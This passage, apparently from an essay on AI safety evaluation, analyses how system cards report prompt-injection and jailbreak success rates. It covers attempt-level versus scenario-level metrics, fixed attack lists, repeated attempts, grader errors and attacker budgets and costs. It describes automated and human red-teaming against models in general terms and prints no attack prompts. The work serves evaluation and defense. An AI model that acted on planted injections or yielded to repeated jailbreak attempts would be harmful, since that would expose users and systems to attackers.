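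A similar test of computer use, where the model operates a graphical interface, had 14 scenarios. Opus 5's attempt-level rate was almost the same, at 0.54%, but every success came in a single scenario. The percentages are again consistent with 200 attempts per scenario, which would mean 15 successes in that one. The attempt-level rates don't show whether a model is weak in one scenario or slightly weak in a third of them.

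Which model looks safer also depends on the rate used. With probes on, Sonnet 5 has half of Opus 5's attempt-level rate but fails in one more scenario. That difference is too small to mean much, since the attempt-level rates correspond to about 7 and 14 successes in 8,000 attempts.

With probes, Mythos 5's attempt-level rate was slightly lower, but the number of scenarios with a success rose from 8 to 11. A safeguard that only blocks attacks could not increase that number if the same attempts and answers were replayed. Chance is a likely explanation. If attempts on a scenario succeed 0.5% of the time, 200 attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success, so a second run can easily give a different count. The attacker may also have tried other approaches once the probes blocked the usual ones.

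### From one attempt to a hundred

Suppose 5% of all attempts succeed and an attacker makes ten on each request. If the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, the share of requests with at least one success is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%

If the same 5% of requests fail every time and the others never do, the share stays at 5% no matter how long the attacker continues. The share is highest, at 50%, when no request fails more than once.

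Published results for Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, fall between the two cases. On a Gray Swan benchmark, strong prompt injections succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, the rates would be 38% with ten and 99% with a hundred, so the measured rate is close to the independent one at ten attempts but well below it at a hundred.

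A simple model comes close to the measured rate of 33.6% after ten attempts. It assumes that 63% of the scenarios are vulnerable, each with a 7.5% chance of success per attempt, and that the other 37% withstand every attempt. This gives an average of 4.7% for one attempt and a predicted rate of 34.1% after ten. The real scenarios probably vary more gradually, and some of the 37% might fail after a thousand attempts. But the fit shows why the average rate for one attempt isn't enough to calculate the rate for a hundred, which also depends on how vulnerability varies between scenarios.

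The same problem affects tests without a deliberate attacker. Anthropic ran 61 malicious coding requests ten times each on Opus 5, and the model refused 89% of the time. That average is consistent with very different levels of protection against someone who can resubmit a request. The other 11% of runs could all come from seven requests that the model hardly ever refuses, or they could include at least one run of every request. If each run independently had an 11% chance of not being refused, the model would fail to refuse about 42 of the 61 requests at least once in ten runs.

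### Fifteen attempts from a fixed list

Gray Swan also maintains a benchmark of fixed attacks, built with the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and several developers. The version in the Opus 5 card has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks from a public competition, selected because they worked on many models. The score is the probability that an attacker finds a working attack within k attempts.

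With a fixed list, evaluators can calculate such a probability exactly. If a scenario has N attacks and s of them succeed, an attacker who tries k of them at random has a success probability of

1 − C(N − s, k) / C(N, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The list has about 40 attacks per scenario. If two of 40 work, the probability is 5% for one attempt, 44% for ten, 62% for fifteen and 100% for all forty. Averaged over scenarios, the score at k = 1 is the attempt-level rate, and at k = N it is the scenario-level rate for the whole list. The attempt budget k therefore moves the score gradually from one metric to the other.

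The last column of the next table shows what fifteen independent attempts with equal chances would give.

| Model | 1 attempt | 15 attempts | 15, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 37.6% |

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses a longer list of 1,810 attacks from the same source. Within fifteen attempts, the attack success rate was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's rate in Anthropic's card was 20.0%, so the score depends on the list and the set-up, and Astra's 8.5% is not directly comparable with Opus 5's 2.0%. Each model can still be roughly compared with Sol. Astra's rate is about a third of Sol's in OpenAI's test, and Opus 5's is a tenth of Sol's in Anthropic's. This suggests that Opus 5 is more robust than Astra, especially as Anthropic tested Opus 5 without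 additional safeguards and OpenAI tested Astra with them. Different attacks could still change the order.

Anthropic warns that fixed lists of attacks can give a false sense of security, because a model may resist known attacks and fail against new ones. In its own results, a fixed list and an automated attacker rank models differently. On the Gray Swan list, Sonnet 5's attack success rate within fifteen attempts is 5.9%, slightly higher than Opus 4.8's and almost three times Opus 5's. In coding, the automated attacker, Shade, succeeded against Sonnet 5 in fewer scenarios than against either Opus model. The Gray Swan list also covers computer use and other tools, which may explain part of the difference.

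### How OpenAI counts

Astra has two failure rates of 8.5%, which a reader would take for the same result if the units were left out. On OpenAI's cyber jailbreak evaluations, the model refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so 8.5% is its average failure rate over requests. The 8.5% from the Gray Swan list is the chance that at least one of fifteen attempts succeeds.

The Astra card also uses both kinds of metric for other tests. On indirect prompt injection (instructions planted in third-party material), OpenAI averages the defender's success over all queries to the model, and the score rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. The failure rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, a factor of 18. If the attacks were independent, an agent that met a hundred of them would have a 19% chance of failing at least once, down from 98%. The attacks come from GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI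 also uses in adversarial training, so the score is closer to a measure of robustness against known attacks than against unseen ones.

OpenAI reports union accuracy for jailbreaks that develop over several messages. The attacker gets n attempts, and the model passes only if it avoids unsafe help in all of them. These attackers adapt to the model's answers, and OpenAI kept them out of training. For a separate test with a fixed set of jailbreaks, OpenAI reports the average share refused. Half of the prompts in this test come from an attacker that OpenAI left out of training. The prompts were made to defeat earlier GPT models, which partly explains those models' lower scores.

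OpenAI uses a metric between average and union accuracy in its evaluations hub, a page that collects safety results for its models. For StrongReject, an academic jailbreak benchmark, it calculates "goodness@0.1", the model's safety against the most effective 10% of jailbreak techniques for each prompt. Suppose a model fails against one of 20 techniques on every prompt. Its average safety is 95%, and its union score is zero. The top 10% would be two techniques per prompt, one successful and one not, so the score is 50% if it averages over them.

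The unit being scored also matters within a conversation. In OpenAI's simulated conversations about mental health, the score is the share of the assistant's messages that comply with policy. Anthropic's multi-turn tests count the share of conversations in which the model behaved appropriately throughout, so one inappropriate message fails the whole conversation, as one successful attack does in union accuracy. Opus 5 scored 91% on 120 conversations about election integrity. If each conversation had ten messages, and each message independently had a 99% chance of being acceptable, about 90% of conversations would pass, so two developers could report 99% and 90% for the same behaviour.

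### Pooling different kinds of task

Most current cards separate results by surface, the setting in which the model works. Results can differ so much between surfaces that an average would describe neither, as in VentureBeat's account of the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6. In a coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. In a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with safeguards. The last two figures match 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14, the number in Opus 5's computer-use test.

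Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model from October, has a similar imbalance. On a Gray Swan benchmark, it was less resistant than larger Claude models, and most of its remaining vulnerability was in graphical computer use, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026). Someone who wants the model only for coding would learn little from the pooled score.

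Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) summarises its results without combining them into one score. The model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection evaluation, so no weighted average of those results would put it clearly behind Opus 5. The summary lists the handling of malicious requests separately, where Opus 5.5 had the lowest refusal rate of the models Anthropic compared. Averaging this with the improved prompt injection results would have hidden the low refusal rate.

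Even a perfect score on one surface has a margin of error. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a success rate of zero across 129 browser scenarios, with the model running in Anthropic's own software. If the scenarios were a random sample of browser tasks, the same attackers could still succeed in up to 2.3% of such tasks, at 95% confidence. VentureBeat reports that the tests in the Opus 4.8 card also used 129 web environments, attacked by professional red-teamers (people who attack a system in order to test it). Results depend on how skilled and persistent such people are, which the 2.3% doesn't account for.

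### When the grader is wrong

A program can check an image classifier's answer against the label without error, as long as the label is correct. A language model produces text, so a person or another model (the grader) has to judge whether the text gives harmful help, and graders make mistakes.

Suppose a model never gives harmful help, but the grader wrongly flags 2% of its answers. The attempt-level rate is then 2%, which is wrong but small. If each request faces 20 attacks and the grader's errors are independent, the share of requests flagged at least once is

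1 − 0.98²⁰ = 33%

If a grader wrongly marks 2% of safe responses as harmful, and its errors are independent, a perfectly safe model has a 98% chance of appearing to fail a request that is attempted 200 times. For image classifiers, measured union accuracy is an upper bound on accuracy against all allowed attacks. This no longer holds when the grader can be wrong, because false alarms can push the measured value below the true one.

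Low success rates make the problem worse. In a test the size of Anthropic's coding evaluation, a grader that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in a thousand would by itself cause about 7 of 40 scenarios to be counted as successful attacks, as many as Sonnet 5 had in total. The grader must wrongly flag fewer than about one harmless answer in 3,900 to keep the expected share of wrongly flagged scenarios below 5% with 200 attempts per scenario.

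Independent errors are close to the worst case for a given error rate. A grader that misreads a particular topic will flag many answers to the same few requests, so the union rises less. When an attack works repeatedly, missed harmful answers affect the union less than the average. If the grader misses 20% of harmful answers, the attempt-level rate falls by a fifth, but the grader misses all five harmful answers to a request only 0.03% of the time.

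People can correct the union by reading flagged answers, stopping at the first real failure on each request. Some tests avoid judging text. For jailbreaks aimed at cyberattacks, Anthropic gives each task a concrete goal inside an isolated environment, and an automated check determines whether the attacker reached it. This works for actions with a visible result, but not for most harmful advice.

### Why no list of attacks is complete

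With a perturbation limit of 8/255, each colour channel of a pixel in an 8-bit image can take up to 17 values, so the perturbation set of one CIFAR-10 image has up to 17³⁰⁷² members. But the set has a boundary, so strict robust accuracy is well defined.

Free text has no agreed boundary of this kind. The attacker only has to keep the purpose of a request, and can change its wording, language or length, spread it over several messages, or put it in a document that the model will open. A limit on how many words may change would exclude attacks that anyone can carry out. A union over 1,130 attacks therefore describes only those attacks, and a model with a low failure rate may still fail against a simple attack that nobody has thought of.

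Fixed lists of attacks also stop distinguishing between models once every model scores close to 100%, whether the score is average or union accuracy. Anthropic stopped reporting an earlier Gray Swan benchmark because its models had been at or near the maximum score for several releases, and OpenAI dropped two of its own prompt injection tests for the same reason. Adaptive attackers delay this problem because they can look for new weaknesses, but their results depend on how good the attacker is and how long it runs.

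### What an attempt costs

If the attacks don't adapt, a larger budget leaves the expected attempt-level rate unchanged but makes the estimate of it more precise. The scenario-level rate rises or stays the same. With an adaptive attacker, later attempts may succeed more often than earlier ones, so a larger budget can raise both rates.

Anthropic's attempt-level rate pools the attempts from all scenarios. This equals the average of the scenarios' separate rates if every scenario gets the same number of attempts, but not if the attacker stops early. For example, an attacker might have a budget of ten attempts in each of two scenarios, where attacks always work in the first and never in the second. If the attacker makes all 20 attempts, 10 succeed, so the pooled rate is 50%. If it moves on after its first success, it makes one attempt in the first scenario and ten in the second, so the pooled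 rate is 1 in 11, or 9%. The average of the two scenarios' rates, 100% and 0%, is 50% in both cases, and so is the scenario-level rate.

Attack budgets are hard to compare because an attempt can be a single planted message or a whole conversation. The Opus 5 card reports effort in several units. In Anthropic's cyber test, an attacking model could make up to 400 calls to Opus 5, saw when the safeguards blocked it and could return to an earlier point. Gray Swan's automated attacker made 150 attempts per task and completed none. The testing firm 10a Labs spent around 16 hours and also completed none, while Trajectory Labs spent roughly 100 hours and completed one task, with prompts that Anthropic doesn't expect to work widely. Combining the three outside tests gives one completed task, whereas the results from Gray Swan or 10a Labs alone would give none.

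Calls, attempts and hours can't be converted into one another, and none of them gives the cost in money. The same card is more specific about tests in which Opus 5 was the attacker. The UK AI Security Institute allowed 100 million tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) per attempt on simulated networks, and noted that a higher limit would probably improve the results. The equivalent figures for attacks on a model would be the tokens and working hours spent on each scenario, including those spent developing the attack beforehand.

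If each attempt cost ten cents, an invented price, the 8,000 coding attempts on Opus 5 would cost $800, or about $18 per success. In the one vulnerable computer-use scenario, a success would cost about $1.30, if each scenario received 200 attempts. An attacker would spend $20 on each of the 27 coding scenarios without a success, and the cost of breaking those is unknown. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know the exact set-up they are attacking and that repeated attempts make detection more likely, so their costs would be higher.
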